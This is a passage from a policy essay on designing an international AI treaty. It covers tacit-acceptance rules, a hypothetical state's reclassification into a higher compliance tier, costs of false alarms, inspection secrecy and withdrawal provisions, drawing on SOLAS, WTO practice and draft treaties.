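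### Letting a decision stand unless states reject it

The last part is what happens if the parties do nothing. Two existing regimes make inaction count as approval.

The first is shipping. The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it could enter into force. Governments were slow to accept, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules. Once the parties' committee adopts an amendment, it counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The amendment takes effect six months after it is accepted.

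A SOLAS party that objects to such an amendment is not bound by it. An AI treaty could not copy this opt-out for reclassification, because the state most likely to object is the one moving to a higher tier. The SOLAS timetable of one year plus six months is also too slow, because an AI time horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in that time.

The WTO uses a stronger default, reverse consensus. Under the earlier GATT system, a panel's report took effect only if every member agreed to adopt it, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt a report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. Rejection would therefore need the winning country's agreement, and members have never rejected a report this way.

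Full reverse consensus would make reclassification almost impossible to stop, even after an obvious mistake. It would be better to let a large majority stop it. For example, a reclassification could become final 30 days after the appeal unless two-thirds of the other parties vote it down. A state with a few loyal allies could not block its own reclassification, but the parties could still reject a plainly wrong decision. Under this rule, Bangladesh would have had to persuade two-thirds of the other governments to vote for a delay. The two draft treaties have the opposite default, since emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them.

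### One state, month by month

A hypothetical state has a growing technology industry and data centres with the computing power of 7,000 H100s. The treaty has been in force for a year, so the compute threshold has fallen to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Month | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A new data centre raises capacity to 14,000 H100s | One criterion met, no new duties |
| 2 | A company declares a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, to start in 30 days | Two criteria met; provisional duties begin a week later |
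| 3 | The run goes ahead with inspectors present, and the state appeals | Duties continue |
| 4 | The model passes one of the three tests | Third criterion not met, but two are enough |
| 5 | The panel rejects the appeal, and the 30-day voting period opens | Duties continue |
| 6 | 35 per cent of the other parties vote against reclassification | The two-thirds vote fails, so the classification is final |
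| 9 | The licensing law is due | Second stage of duties |
| 12 | Payments for inspections begin | Full duties |
| 20 | An old data centre closes, and capacity falls to 8,000 H100s | The state stays in the upper tier |

In its appeal, the state argues that 3,000 of its chips belong to a weather service and cannot be used with the others for training. The panel agrees but still counts 11,000 chips. If it had excluded 5,000 chips, the state would have met only one criterion and its provisional duties would have ended in month 5.

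The company has to declare the run in advance because 14,000 chips could complete it in about four days. If the provisional duties started only when the run crossed the threshold, they would start after the model was finished. If a company hid its run, the duties would start when the run was discovered.

Final classification comes four months after the trigger, by which time one doubling is expected. But the first duties apply after a week, when expected growth is only about 4 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from this provisional stage, which allows more care in the later steps.

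### Consent and sovereignty

States would agree to the procedure when they joined, but not to the particular decision that moved them between tiers. Many governments would find this hard to accept for a technology so important to their armed forces and economies. VOA reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. At the UN Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

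The United States and China would start in the upper tier under any plausible criteria, so automatic graduation would not add to their duties. It would mostly bind countries that were catching up. India, France or South Korea would promise in advance to accept heavier duties on reaching a level the two leaders had already passed. They would reasonably want something in return, such as access to chips or a real vote on the thresholds. Keeping the upper tier separate from seats on the council would also help, because otherwise graduation would bring both heavier duties and a coveted seat.

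The same opinion piece in The Indian Express argues that a decade-long consensus process cannot keep pace with AI. It proposes agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, within a set of separate arrangements instead of one treaty. Governments could start with a trigger limited to testing, which would be easier to accept than a change of tier. But it would not settle what a state must do if its companies' models fail the tests.

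### False alarms

A rule that flags states quickly will sometimes flag the wrong ones. Suppose it flags five states and only one has a dangerous capability. The other four go through several months of unnecessary inspections. If the inspections cost each of those four $5 million, the total waste is $20 million, which seems a tolerable price for catching the fifth state early.

The calculation changes if the provisional duty is to stop using the chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for four months would cost about $58 million, and the four innocent states would lose over $230 million between them. Governments would fight every classification, and they might be right to do so. A duty as severe as a shutdown should require separate evidence about a particular model.

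Repeated mistakes would also damage the technical body's reputation, and the parties would begin to vote down its decisions out of habit. The body should publish the share of its provisional classifications that the panel overturns. If that share is high, the thresholds need changing.

### Secrecy

Inspectors cannot confirm a training run without learning something about it. The MIRI draft would require the state to report the training code, the data and the planned computation for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. To limit leaks, sensitive material would stay on the premises and inspectors would be forbidden to remove data. But a company in Seoul or Paris might still hesitate to show its best methods to the governments of its two largest competitors. Inspectors who worked only for the technical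 body would be easier to accept.

A state could also hide the work. Large data centres are difficult to conceal because of their size and electricity use, but as the compute needed for dangerous training falls, much smaller ones would eventually be enough. The MIRI draft provides for inspections at 24 hours' notice and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum. However, both council members would have to approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. A majority vote that excluded the suspected state would be a better safeguard.

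Military programmes are the hardest case because a government that refuses to admit inspectors to a defence laboratory might be protecting ordinary secrets or hiding a prohibited system. The rule could treat refusal as meeting the criterion the inspectors were trying to check. This would give an honest government a reason to cooperate, but a government determined to cheat would lose nothing by refusing if it was already in the upper tier.

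### Leaving after reclassification

A state that dislikes its new tier may leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the state's capability could increase eightfold in that time if its duties ended as soon as it gave notice. The duties should therefore continue until the withdrawal takes effect, including the provisional duties of a state that gives notice during its appeal.

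Scher and colleagues go much further, requiring a departing state to move its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment out of its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Other parties could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence, including by military attack as a last resort. The draft presents this as a deterrent, and also mentions remote switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

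Few governments would sign an agreement that let others disarm or attack them for leaving, unless they already believed the alternative was catastrophe. The drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist now. They also cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions so that it could have nuclear weapons.

A milder approach would tie the supply of advanced chips to membership. A state that depended on imports would lose new supplies as soon as it gave notice that it was leaving, and its existing chips would become outdated. This could deter most countries that a graduation rule was likely to move from leaving. It would do much less to deter the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or China, which is building its own industry.
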